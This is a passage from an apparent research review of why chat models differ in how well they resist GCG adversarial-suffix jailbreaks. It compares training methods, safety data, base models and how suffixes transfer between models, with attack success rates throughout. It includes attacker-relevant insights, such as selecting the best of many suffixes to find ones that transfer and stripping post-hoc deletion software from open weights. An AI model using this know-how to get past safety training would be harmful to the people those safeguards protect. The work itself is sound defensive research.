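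Starling is OpenChat 3.5 after a round of RLHF, so if preference training had made Starling robust, OpenChat should be clearly weaker.

In Mazeika and colleagues' results, Starling is less robust than OpenChat on most measures. It complied with more direct requests, and GCG succeeded on it more often with both separate and universal suffixes. Human-written jailbreak prompts succeeded on 76.3% of requests to Starling and 64.0% of requests to OpenChat. The reward covered both helpfulness and harmlessness but probably favoured helpfulness, so training would have moved the model towards complying.

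The pair is not an exact before-and-after comparison. Mazeika and colleagues tested a version of OpenChat labelled 1210, apparently for 10 December, but Starling was first released in November, so it must have come from an earlier version. The differences between the two models therefore include whatever OpenChat's developers changed in the meantime.

Meade and colleagues tested the original OpenChat 3.5, a better match for Starling alpha, and gave both models the same safety message. They single out OpenChat as an exception among the models without preference training for safety, because suffixes made for other models mostly failed on it. Some of Starling's apparent resistance may therefore come from OpenChat or from the shared message. Attacking both models with and without the message, using the same requests and judge, would separate these possibilities.

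### Newer comparisons of training methods

More recent studies have compared training methods on newer models, and some include GCG among their attacks. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. They first fine-tuned it lightly on about 3,600 answers in which DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, reasoned through harmful requests before replying. They then trained separate versions of the resulting model with further SFT, with DPO, and with reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and about the same amount of computation for each.

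In the SFT version, the model was trained to imitate eight DeepSeek-R1 answers per prompt. For DPO, a reward model ranked eight answers and the team formed four pairs from them. In reinforcement learning, the model generated its own answers and was rewarded for safety on harmful prompts and for helpfulness on harmless ones. The team also trained a version with reinforcement learning but no written reasoning.

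The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the team had to adapt GCG. They optimized the suffix to make a harmful answer appear immediately after the marker that opens the reasoning, in place of the reasoning. They ran the attack on HarmBench requests and judged the responses with the HarmBench classifier.

With an equal mix of harmful and harmless training prompts, the attack succeeded on about 10% of requests after reinforcement learning and 18% after SFT. These totals combine the rates Kim and colleagues report for answers with complete reasoning and answers with broken reasoning. The 8-point difference is probably real but small compared with the gap between Vicuna and Llama-2-chat. DPO was also less robust than reinforcement learning with reasoning.

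Reinforcement learning helped more against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary language until it works, than against GCG suffixes. Among answers with complete reasoning, PAIR succeeded on 27% of requests after SFT and 6% after reinforcement learning, a difference of 21 percentage points. GCG succeeded on 17% after SFT and 7% after reinforcement learning, a difference of 10 points.

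The reinforcement learning version without written reasoning was less safe than the SFT version with reasoning under GCG, but safer under PAIR, so reinforcement learning on its own gave no consistent advantage. The comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning also isn't perfectly matched. Both used the same prompts, but SFT trained the model to copy DeepSeek-R1's text, while reinforcement learning selected among the model's own answers by how safe they were.

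In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of additional reinforcement learning for safety on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3. A language model acting as critic gave each answer a reward of +1 if it was safe and −1 if it contained a violation.

The extra training barely changed GCG's success rate, which went from 65.6% to 62.6% on AdvBench requests and from 36.5% to 38.3% on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests. This is a direct test of reward training against suffixes, but the training also had little effect without them. On plain harmful requests, the success rate was 24% to 28% before the extra training, depending on the model, and 22% to 25% afterwards. Since the reward barely changed how the models answered direct requests, it can't be expected to protect them against suffixes.

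In the same study, SFT worked far better when it taught a different behavior. Sel and colleagues inserted harmful passages into safe answers and fine-tuned the models to delete each passage with a command and then continue safely. GCG's success rate fell to 6.6% on AdvBench and 5.7% on HEx-PHI, although the training data contained no GCG suffixes. Adding reinforcement learning to this SFT lowered the rates only slightly, to 4.7% and 4.3%. These rates changed very little when the attacker also searched for suffixes that would suppress the deletion commands.

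This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT is inherently fragile. GCG is designed to make a model start a harmful answer. The model trained by SFT had learned to recover after such a start, which made it much more robust than one trained with a safety reward.

Other recent work favours reinforcement learning. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, trained two versions of a 7B reasoning model on the safety dataset STAR-1, one by SFT and one by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning version was safer and slightly better at mathematics than the original. They measured safety with AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, and AIR-Bench, which covers risks named in regulations. Neither benchmark involves searching for a suffix on the attacked model.

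Jia and colleagues also found that the benefit of SFT depended heavily on the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same dataset, STAR-1, raised the average AttaQ score by 0.39 for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny, which started with a higher score. STAR-1's answers also came from DeepSeek-R1, which the team thinks made them easier for the first model to learn from. A comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning on a single model may therefore partly measure how well the example answers suit that model.

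A more direct test would use a model whose developer has published its weights after each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI has done this for its Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 models, releasing separate versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. None of the studies discussed here attacked those versions. Running GCG several times on each, with the same requests, template and judge, would show at which stage suffixes become harder to find. But each stage also uses its own training data, so if robustness rose sharply after DPO, the test would not show whether the method or the new examples had caused it.

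## Whether safety data explains the gap

GCG's success rate changed little in the few studies that varied only the training method, so differences in training data may explain the gap. Meta trained Llama-2-chat on a large collection of harmful requests and safe ways to answer them, while the developers of Vicuna and Zephyr added nothing comparable. But not all kinds of safety data protect a model against suffixes. GCG still broke models within 100 steps after they had learned from examples to refuse almost every direct harmful request. Training on prompts that GCG had produced stopped the attack almost completely, without RLHF.

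### Three kinds of safety data

An example refusal is a harmful request followed by an answer that declines it, for use in SFT.

A comparison consists of a harmful request and two answers, with the safer one marked as better. Developers use it to train a reward model or to train the chat model directly with DPO. Unlike an example refusal, it also contains the answer the model should avoid.

An attack prompt is a request in a form designed to make a model misbehave. People can write them by hand, as in red teaming, or a program can search for them. The developer has to pair each one with a refusal or a comparison, so attack prompts overlap with those two categories of data. They extend training to the unusual inputs on which the model is most likely to fail.

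Vicuna's only safety data was examples of ChatGPT refusing requests, and Zephyr's was whatever refusals remained from its teacher model. Llama-2-chat was trained on all three kinds of safety data, although its attack prompts were written by people rather than generated by an algorithm.

Adding adversarial prompts to the training data does not guarantee a safer model. Koala's developers added them to its SFT data for that purpose. Yet in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, an earlier version of their study of 13 models, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found that even without an attack, Koala answered harmfully 20.4% of the time and Vicuna 7B 12.0%, averaged over five sets of requests. The answers paired with Koala's adversarial prompts may have been poor, or its older base model, Llama 1, may explain the difference.

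### Models trained on example refusals

Meade and colleagues fine-tuned several models from the Llama 2 7B base to test whether supervised fine-tuning alone could make a model robust. Four of them used the same chat template and safety system prompt as Llama-2-chat, so comparing these four with Llama-2-chat 7B holds the base model, template and system prompt constant.

The team wanted to know whether the distilled model would share Llama-2-chat 7B's resistance to adversarial suffixes. They had Llama-2-chat answer the prompts from single-turn ShareGPT conversations, then trained the base model on the resulting conversations for one epoch.

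The second model was trained on Saferpaca, which adds safety demonstrations to 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Saferpaca comes in versions with 100 to 2,000 safety examples. The team describes it as containing a few hundred safety examples, but they used the largest version, in which about one example in eleven was about safety.

The third model was trained with SelfAlign, a method that needs no stronger chat model as a teacher. People write a few guidelines, and a base model generates its own demonstrations from these and a handful of worked examples. The fourth model was trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 high-quality examples of general assistance.

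The table shows how often each model answered harmfully without a suffix, as judged by Llama Guard, and how many percentage points GCG had added after 100 steps. The average covers AdvBench and four other sets of requests, on subjects including hate speech, fraud and theft.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, AdvBench (%) | Harmful answers, average of five sets (%) | Points added by GCG after 100 steps |
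|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | Meta's full training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Distilled model | Llama-2-chat's answers | 0.0 | 0.2 | 40 or more |
| Saferpaca model | General instructions and 2,000 safety examples | 4.0 | 2.1 | 40 or more |
| SelfAlign model | Self-generated demonstrations | 0.0 | 4.8 | 40 or more |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | ChatGPT conversations | 8.0 | 12.0 | 40 or more |
| LIMA model | 1,000 general examples | 76.0 | 63.2 | Not compared |

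Example refusals in the training data had a large effect on how the models answered direct requests. The LIMA and Saferpaca models started from the same base and trained for three passes with the same settings, but the LIMA model answered harmfully 63.2% of the time and the Saferpaca model 2.1%. The general parts of the two datasets also differ, so the safety examples may not account for all of the difference. Meta's safety message can't account for any of it, because both models had it. The message did little to stop the LIMA model from complying with harmful requests, as it still complied with 19 of the 25 from AdvBench.

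The same examples gave little protection against GCG, as the last column shows. The fine-tuned models still had some resistance, though. Most suffixes in the study raised the rate of harmful answers by about 50 percentage points or less on the model used to find them.

Suffixes optimized on other models often worked on the Saferpaca model, so an attacker didn't always need access to it. Such suffixes almost never worked on Llama-2-chat 7B.

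The suffixes also worked on requests not used in the search. On four fine-tuned models, suffixes optimized on 25 AdvBench requests did slightly better on 25 new ones from the same benchmark. They also worked on requests for hate speech and on controversial topics, which differ a lot from AdvBench. They were less effective on Q-Harm, a set of questions from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. But one of the team's sample questions from that set asks which country the Dutch live in, so some of the questions probably can't produce a harmful answer.

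A single suffix overcame refusals on several subjects. This suggests that the models had not learned a separate refusal for each subject, since a suffix found on one subject should then often have failed on another. Adding example refusals on more subjects would therefore probably reduce compliance with direct requests but do little against suffixes.

The quality of the safety examples also matters. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7B reasoning model on three safety datasets, and only STAR-1 improved safety in every category of harm they tested. The other two brought small gains or made the model worse. SafeChain, for example, lowered the model's score on explicit content from 0.52 to 0.49. These tests used adversarial questions instead of suffixes, so they show only that training on safety examples can fail even against questions, which are easier to resist.

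### Why the student copied the refusals but not the resistance

The distilled model is the most direct test of whether distillation passes on robustness. It gave only one harmful answer across all five sets of plain requests, which makes it almost as safe as its teacher on those requests. But in the first 100 steps, GCG made rapid progress on the distilled model and none on the teacher. A high refusal rate on plain requests is therefore poor evidence that a model resists adversarial suffixes.

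One reason is that text reveals very little about how firmly a model refuses. Suppose the teacher complies with a certain kind of request one time in a million and the student one time in a thousand. On a benchmark of a few hundred such requests, both would usually refuse every time.

Suppose a suffix multiplies each model's odds of complying by 3,000. The student's odds rise to 3 to 1, so it complies 75% of the time. The teacher's rise to about 0.003 to 1, so it complies 0.3% of the time. The two models looked the same before the attack, and the student could not have learned the difference from its training text, because a refusal reads the same however likely it was.

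Another reason is that the training prompts covered only a small part of the inputs a model can receive. ShareGPT users mostly asked ordinary questions, and presumably none of them added a 20-token GCG suffix to a request. The student learned what its teacher writes after ordinary prompts. Many different models would fit those examples equally well and still respond differently to unusual prompts.

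For example, a student might learn to refuse whenever a request contains words such as "bomb" and has the usual form of a question. This rule would reproduce nearly all of the teacher's refusals in the training data. It would not have been enough for the teacher, which had also trained on disguised requests. We don't know whether either model follows such a rule, but a student trained to imitate the teacher on ordinary prompts could learn one.

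The experiment leaves open whether Llama-2-chat's resistance comes from its preference training or from the attack prompts it was trained on, since the student had neither. The student's training was also much shorter. A useful follow-up would train a student on Llama-2-chat's answers to prompts that contain suffixes. If that student became resistant, example refusals would be enough when the training prompts include suffixes. Because the teacher's weights are open, a developer could also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. This would test whether the student needs information about how firmly the teacher refuses, which the text alone doesn't provide.

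### The safety data behind Llama-2-chat

Meta used safety data at every stage of Llama-2-chat's fine-tuning. For SFT, annotators wrote adversarial prompts and safe answers, and Meta mixed these into the general examples. For RLHF, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two can conflict, which may make a single model less accurate at scoring both.

Meta also used context distillation. The chat model answered adversarial prompts with a safety instruction placed before each one. Meta then fine-tuned the model on those answers with the instruction removed, so the model learned to respond as if the instruction were always there. The rounds of red teaming supplied further training data.

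One of Meta's experiments varied the amount of safety data while keeping the helpfulness data fixed. As the safety data increased, answers scored better on the safety reward model, and the worst answers became rarer. Helpfulness scores stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the amount of safety data affects how a model responds to prompts written by people, but it doesn't show how it affects a search for suffixes.

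Vicuna and Zephyr had no safety reward model, no context distillation and no red-teaming rounds. Llama-2-chat's advantage could come from any of these or from their combination.

Meade and colleagues' models give some reason to doubt that the SFT components are enough. Context distillation and safety SFT both train a model to reproduce safe answers, and the distilled, Saferpaca and SelfAlign models had a good deal of this training. The comparison isn't exact, however, because Meta's prompts were more adversarial.

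Safety comparisons and red teaming aren't clearly enough to make a model robust either, since Baichuan 2 had both and was still easy to attack. If safety data explains why Llama-2-chat is more robust than Baichuan 2, the two models' data must differ in amount or quality.

The attack prompts in Meta's data can't have included GCG suffixes, because Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, the same month that Zou and colleagues published GCG. Any protection the data gave against GCG must have carried over from other kinds of prompt.

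None of the studies discussed here trained Llama-2-chat with one of these components left out. The cleanest experiment would start from the Llama 2 base and train one version with all the safety data and others that each omit one component, such as the safety reward model or the red teamers' prompts. Running GCG several times on each version would show which omission makes suffixes easier to find. Outside researchers can't repeat Meta's training exactly without its data, but they could run the same experiment with public datasets.

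### Training on prompts found by GCG

Mazeika and colleagues built R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) to train a model against GCG while the search is still running. The main obstacle was that running a new GCG search for every training example would be very slow.

They solved this by keeping a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training, each with its own target string. In each round, the program draws eight prompts and improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model. It then computes the training losses on the improved prompts, updates the model's weights, and returns the prompts to the pool. Every 50 rounds, it resets a random fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

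Over 500 rounds, the program improves prompts 4,000 times. A full search takes 20 minutes, so starting from scratch every time would take about 1,330 GPU-hours. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. With the resets included, each prompt gets about 40 steps of GCG on average, compared with 500 in a standard attack. This can work because a prompt keeps its earlier progress and the model changes only a little between rounds.

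The training adds up three losses. Here x is an attack prompt, t its target string, and p(t | x) the probability that the model writes the target:

away loss = −log(1 − p(t | x))

toward loss = −log p(refusal | x)

The away loss is high when the model is likely to write the target, so it opposes GCG's objective. The toward loss trains the model to write one fixed refusal instead of the target. A model could keep both losses low by refusing everything, so the third loss trains it to keep answering harmless questions. This loss is ordinary SFT on UltraChat, the dialogue dataset also used to train Zephyr.

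The away loss has the same weakness as SFT on refusals because it almost disappears once the model behaves well. If a suffix gives the target a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.92. If the weight update cuts that probability to 0.01, the loss also falls to 0.01, and the model has little left to learn from that prompt. GCG then changes the suffix to raise the probability again, which restores the loss.

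R2D2's training examples become harder as the model improves, unlike a fixed set of refusals. Mazeika and colleagues write that Jain and colleagues had earlier tried adversarial training on a fixed set of harmful prompts, without searching for attacks against the model during training, and reported negative results.

### What R2D2 protects against

R2D2 and Zephyr have the same base model, but GCG's success rate on the standard HarmBench requests was zero against R2D2 and 90.5% against Zephyr. Over all 400 text requests, its success rate was 5.9% against R2D2 and 31.8% against Llama-2-chat 7B. Half of the 400 are standard requests, so GCG must have succeeded against R2D2 on about 12% of the other half, the contextual and copyright requests.

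R2D2's training included no RLHF or DPO, so a model can become highly resistant to GCG without either. But the method differs from plain SFT because its toward loss makes a refusal more likely and its away loss makes a harmful opening to the same prompt less likely, much as a comparison does in preference training. Repeating the training without the away loss, so that the model only imitates refusals, could test whether the prompts alone are enough.

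The comparison between R2D2 and Zephyr also has a flaw. Zephyr went through DPO for helpfulness and R2D2 did not, so part of the gap might come from DPO making Zephyr more compliant. Zephyr after SFT but before DPO would be a better control. Leaving out DPO is unlikely to explain most of a 90-point difference, because Vicuna had no DPO either and GCG succeeded on 90.0% of requests to it.

The protection was much weaker against attacks that don't resemble GCG. The rewriting attack PAIR succeeded on 57.5% of the standard requests, and TAP, which explores several lines of rewriting at once, on 76.5%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that developers may need to train against several kinds of attack.

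Even GCG's 0% success rate on R2D2 calls for some caution, because R2D2 was trained against GCG. The away loss trains the model not to write particular compliant openings, and GCG searches for suffixes that produce such openings. A model could learn to avoid "Sure, here is" and still comply in other words. The adaptive attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 100% on R2D2, which shows that the model could still be made to comply.

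Averaged over all the attacks in HarmBench, R2D2 was the third most robust model, behind Llama-2-chat 7B and 13B, although it resists GCG far better than they do. This is roughly what we would expect from the prompts used to train each model, since R2D2 was trained on many versions of one attack, while Meta's red teamers presumably tried many different approaches. R2D2's results show that training on attack prompts can produce resistance to suffixes, but Llama-2-chat's broader and more moderate resistance probably has a different source.

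The training may also have made the model less useful. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, which Mazeika and colleagues compare with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. Zephyr, which they call the natural comparison on safety, had scored 7.34 in its developers' own test. Scores from separate tests aren't fully comparable, but the gap with Zephyr could be larger than the half-point gap they report with Mistral.

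### Fine-tuning data that teaches recovery

R2D2 protects a model by stopping it from starting a harmful answer. Sel and colleagues instead used SFT data to train a model to retract a harmful passage with a deletion command, which cut GCG's success rate on AdvBench to 6.6%.

The team made the training examples by taking good, safe answers written by the model they intended to train and inserting each harmful passage at a random point where it fitted the context. They made 300,000 of these examples and mixed in ordinary instruction data to preserve the model's general abilities.

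Starting from the model's own answers was important. An earlier version of the method used conversations in which a model made up both the questions and the answers. A model trained on these won 28.2% of comparisons with a standard chat model, as judged by a stronger model. A model trained on the new data won 49.4%, so the loss of quality had almost disappeared.

Sel and colleagues' fine-tuned models still answered 14–17% of plain harmful queries harmfully, down from 24–28% before the training, yet GCG rarely succeeded against them. Meade and colleagues found nearly the reverse for their Saferpaca model, which answered only 2.1% of direct requests harmfully but was easy to attack with GCG. The two studies used different requests and base models, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But the contrast supports the view that refusing direct requests and resisting suffixes are separate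 abilities that a developer has to train separately.

The deletion commands seem to provide most of the protection. Sel and colleagues tested this on the full version of their method, which adds reinforcement learning to the SFT. The model gave harmful answers to 1% of plain harmful queries, but to 18% when they prevented it from writing the commands, compared with 24% for the original model. They did not repeat this test with GCG suffixes.

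This is a serious limitation for open models, because the model still writes the harmful passage and separate software removes it before the user sees the answer. A company that hosts the model can ensure the software always runs, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out and read the full output. The low attack success rates therefore apply to the model combined with this software, whereas R2D2's refusals are part of its weights.

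## Whether the base model or the teacher explains the gap

The base model can't explain the gap between Vicuna v1.5 and Llama-2-chat, because both started from Llama 2. The teacher, a model whose answers are used to train another, is harder to rule out. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and suffixes found on Vicuna also worked on ChatGPT, which could mean that the two models share a weakness. But suffixes also transfer between models with no known connection, and a model trained on Llama-2-chat's answers was vulnerable even though Llama-2-chat was resistant.

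### HarmBench scores grouped by base model

Mazeika and colleagues tested several chat models that share a base model. The table gives GCG's success rates, in percent, on their 200 standard requests. It omits OpenChat and Starling because their base model is uncertain.

| Base model | Chat model | 7B version | 13B or 14B version | 70B version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama-2-chat | 34.5 | 28.0 | 36.0 |
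| Llama 2 | Orca 2 | 56.0 | 58.0 | – |
| Llama 2 | Vicuna v1.5 | 90.0 | 87.0 | – |
| Mistral 7B | R2D2 | 0.0 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 88.0 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B beta | 90.5 | – | – |
| Llama 1 | Koala | 82.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan 2 chat | 80.5 | 87.0 | – |
| Qwen | Qwen Chat | 79.5 | 83.5 | – |

Some chat models built on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B are easy to attack, and others built on the same base are hard. Attack success rates range from 34.5% to 90.0% for chat models built on the 7B version of Llama 2, depending on what developers did after pretraining. They range from 0.0% to 90.5% for those built on Mistral 7B, though R2D2 is a special case because its training used GCG. Orca 2's scores understate how vulnerable it is.

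Every base model in the table has at least one chat model on which GCG succeeded about 80% of the time or more. Baichuan filtered its pretraining data for safety, perhaps the most direct way to make a base model safer, but its chat models were still easy to attack.

Vicuna didn't become resistant to GCG when its base model changed from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The attack succeeded on at least 90% of requests against both versions, though they were tested on different benchmarks.

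The base model could still matter in ways that can't be seen from these scores. For example, Meta's safety training might have worked less well on Mistral 7B. To find out, a researcher would have to give several base models the same post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) and attack each resulting model. None of the studies discussed here did this.

### Why scores are stable within a family

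Mazeika and colleagues found no relationship between a model's size and how hard it was to attack within six model families, where a family is one chat model in several sizes. Earlier work had suggested that larger models were harder to attack. In the table, scores for different sizes of the same model differ by at most 8 points, while scores for different 7B models differ by as much as 90.5.

The team concluded that training data and algorithms matter far more than model size. That seems right, but it doesn't show which part of the training matters. Models in a family share the same kind of pretraining and the same post-training, so either could explain why their scores are close.

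The Llama 2 rows help to separate the two explanations. Meta pretrained the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 separately, and three developers turned both into chat models, so only chat models of the same size started from identical weights. The success rate differs by 2 to 6.5 points between the two sizes from the same developer, and by 21.5 to 59 points between developers at the same size. Post-training therefore accounts for nearly all the variation among these six models. But the comparison can't measure the effect of pretraining data, because Meta used the same data for both sizes.

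Scores are also less stable under some other attacks. AutoPrompt succeeded on 75.5% of requests to Vicuna 7B but only 47.0% to Vicuna 13B. GCG's universal suffixes succeeded on 20.0%, 8.7% and 5.5% of requests to the three sizes of Llama-2-chat. Chance may explain part of these differences, since the results of universal searches vary widely from run to run.

### The shared-teacher conjecture

Zou and colleagues proposed that a shared teacher might help suffixes transfer. In their transfer tests, newer commercial models looked more robust than GPT-3.5. But they had found the suffixes partly on Vicuna, which they describe as, in some sense, a distilled version of GPT-3.5. In research on image classifiers, attacks often transfer much better between models related by distillation than between independent ones. GPT-3.5 might therefore have been an unusually easy target for these suffixes.

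If the teacher explains the gap, suffixes found on Vicuna alone should work better on GPT-3.5 than on models that had no part in Vicuna's training. The better of two such suffixes succeeded on about 34% of requests to each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 31.7% of requests to Google's PaLM-2. GPT-4 may have supplied some of Vicuna's training conversations, but PaLM-2 has no known connection with Vicuna.

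The PaLM-2 figure isn't quite comparable with those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team generated eight PaLM-2 answers to each request and counted a success if any of them complied, whereas the GPT models got one attempt per request. PaLM-2's success rate for a single answer could be anywhere from about 4%, if only one of the eight answers complied on each successful request, to 31.7%, if all eight did. So the suffixes may have worked far better on GPT-3.5 than on PaLM-2.

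Results for an early Claude model are harder to explain by a shared teacher, because neither Vicuna nor Guanaco is known to have been trained on Claude's outputs. Suffixes found on Vicuna alone succeeded on 2.6% of requests to the Claude model, and a suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco together succeeded on 37.6%.

Zou and colleagues wrote that the ultimate test would be to make similarly distilled versions of Claude, GPT-4 and other models, and see whether attacks on the originals improved. They partly tried this with LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's answers. Suffixes found on these models transferred better than suffixes from their other source models. If a shared teacher were the cause, the improvement should appear mainly on Claude, but we can't tell whether it did because the reported result is an average over several commercial models. The Claude-tuned models might simply have been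 good sources of suffixes for any target.

### Transfer to related and unrelated models

Mazeika and colleagues searched for suffixes on Vicuna and Llama-2-chat together, then transferred them to other models, which allows a wider comparison. The next table shows the results for these models.

| Attacked model | Direct request (%) | Transferred suffix (%) | Share of refusals overturned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
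| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 46.0 | 84.3 | 71 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 14.0 | 64.0 | 58 |
| Koala 7B | 49.5 | 76.4 | 53 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 7.0 | 48.4 | 45 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 16.5 | 45.6 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 35.0 | 55.8 | 32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 7.0 | 21.0 | 15 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | 0.0 | 15.2 | 15 |
| Gemini Pro | 11.5 | 15.6 | 5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 4 |
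| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1 |

Among the commercial models, GPT-3.5 is the easiest target, as the shared-teacher conjecture predicts. Comparing it with Claude and Gemini is unreliable because their developers ran filters that the team couldn't switch off. The comparison with GPT-4 is better evidence, since the team knew of no filters on either OpenAI model. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in size and safety training, and it may also have been one of Vicuna's teachers.

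The open models fit the conjecture less well. Baichuan 2 and Qwen have no known connection with Vicuna or ChatGPT, yet the suffixes overturned a larger share of their refusals than of GPT-3.5's. Koala learned partly from ChatGPT conversations, as Vicuna did, but the suffixes overturned a slightly smaller share of its refusals than of Baichuan 2's. Suffixes can therefore transfer between models without a common teacher, and the Koala result doesn't suggest that having one makes a large difference.

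### Where transfer fails

Meade and colleagues started from the same source models as Zou and colleagues but reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about transfer. They optimized three suffixes on Vicuna 7B, three on both sizes of Vicuna, and three on both sizes of Vicuna and Guanaco. On average, no group added more than about zero points on any of the six models preference-trained for safety. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat, and those optimized only on Vicuna also transferred to Guanaco 7B and Koala 7B.

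The failure on Llama-2-chat is the most informative result about the base model. Vicuna v1.5 7B and Llama-2-chat 7B started from the same weights, but suffixes found on Vicuna didn't work on Llama-2-chat. If chat models simply kept their base model's weaknesses, at least some of these suffixes should have worked on both.

Differences in method don't explain this. Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment with the same settings, judging answers by refusal phrases and taking the best of three suffixes. Their results for Vicuna, Guanaco 7B and MPT-7B-Chat were close to the original ones, but nothing transferred to Llama-2-chat 7B, even with this lenient judging.

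They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4. They warn against reading much into either result, because OpenAI may have changed its models to block such suffixes, and outsiders don't know what filters or system prompts it uses. Still, GPT-3.5 is an exception to their general pattern, because it is preference-trained and Vicuna's suffixes work on it. The shared teacher would explain this exception, but so would weaker safety training, since Baichuan 2 also had preference training for safety and transferred suffixes worked on it.

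Suffixes also failed to transfer between Llama-2-chat 7B and 13B, in either direction, even though the two models share a developer, pretraining data and post-training. This is limited evidence against shared descent as the explanation, because a suffix's failure on another model means little unless it works on its source model, and most of the suffixes found on the 13B model had failed even there. Two of the three suffixes optimized on both sizes at once failed on both.

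The HarmBench results suggest that suffixes can transfer within the Llama-2-chat family. Mazeika and colleagues' suffixes succeeded on 16.8% of requests to the 7B model and 13.0% to the 13B model, two of the models used to find them. They worked about as well on the 70B model, which wasn't used in the search, succeeding on 15.2% of requests. The low rate on the 70B model therefore seems to reflect how hard the whole family is to attack.

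### Suffixes found on Llama 2

Transfer in the opposite direction, from Llama 2 to other models, can be much stronger. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024) reports that the best of 50 suffixes found on Llama 2 worked on 92% of harmful requests to Llama 2 itself. The set also included suffixes that worked on 86% of requests to Mistral, 56% to Vicuna and 50% to GPT-3.5-Turbo.

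These figures are consistent with the near-zero averages from Meade and colleagues, because they reflect the best of 50 suffixes rather than the average of three. If one suffix in 20 transferred well, a set of 50 would contain at least one such suffix 92% of the time, and a set of three only 14%. An attacker who can test many suffixes on the target can therefore find and use the rare ones that transfer well.

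Suffixes found on Llama 2 worked better on Mistral than on Vicuna v1.5, by 30 points, even though Vicuna v1.5 is descended from Llama 2. If transfer depended on a shared base, they should have worked better on Vicuna. Mistral complies with more direct requests, but this doesn't account for the whole difference. If both models complied with direct requests at the rates HarmBench reports, the suffixes overturned about 74% of Mistral's refusals and 44% of Vicuna's. This correction is rough because the two sets of requests may differ. The best suffix may also differ between the two models, so luck could have favoured Mistral.

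Mistral is not generally the easier target either, since GCG run directly on each model overturned more of Vicuna's refusals than of Mistral's. Something other than a shared base model or the target's general weakness must affect which suffixes transfer.

Descent also can't explain why suffixes transfer better in one direction than the other, since Vicuna and Llama-2-chat are equally related whichever one the attacker starts from. Some suffixes found on Llama 2 worked on more than half of the requests to Vicuna, while those found on Vicuna did almost nothing to Llama-2-chat. A plausible reason is that Llama-2-chat is more resistant, so a suffix strong enough to break it is more than strong enough for Vicuna, while one that only just breaks Vicuna is too weak for Llama-2-chat.

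### Similar representations as a cause of transfer

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) jointly tested two possible causes of transfer, which were how strongly a prompt works on its source model and how similarly the source and target models represent text internally. The study covered 20 open models from the newer Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 10,329 attack prompts ten times. The prompts combined 313 harmful requests with 33 ways of disguising or rewording them, so most of the evidence concerns attacks other than GCG suffixes.

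To measure similarity, the team gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal activity at the last token, about four-fifths of the way through the network. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts that the model represented most similarly. They then compared two models' lists:

similarity = neighbours on both lists ÷ neighbours on either list

If two models' lists of 100 neighbours share 60 prompts, the lists contain 140 different prompts in total, and the similarity is 60 ÷ 140, or about 0.43. The measure uses only harmless prompts so that it doesn't depend on how a model refuses.

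Prompts that were strong on one model tended to work on similar models too. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Similarity therefore seems to help transfer without being necessary for it, so prompts may also transfer between dissimilar models such as Llama 2 and Mistral.

This correlation could have other causes, since similar models often come from the same developer and have similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly by training student models on the harmless answers of a teacher from another family. The largest increase in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to 59. In all three pairs they tried, attacks that worked on the student then worked more often on the teacher, including GCG suffixes optimized on the student after its training.

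This experiment is the closest anyone has come to the test that Zou and colleagues proposed, and it supports their conjecture. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers could well have made Vicuna's suffixes more effective against GPT-3.5. Training on harmless answers was enough, so a student doesn't have to copy its teacher's refusals for its suffixes to work better against the teacher.

The main comparison is with the same student before distillation, so it is unclear whether the gain is specific to the teacher or whether further fine-tuning makes a student a better source in general. Training the student on a third model's answers would show which is true. Distillation within a family barely changed similarity, perhaps because the models were already about as similar as they could become.

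The 20 models also didn't include a pair like Vicuna and Llama-2-chat, which have identical starting weights but very different safety training. Two such models might represent harmless prompts similarly and still respond differently to a suffix. Suffixes optimized on Vicuna failed on Llama-2-chat, which suggests that similarity isn't always enough for a suffix to transfer when the target is much harder to attack than the source.

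### Whether a student inherits its teacher's weaknesses

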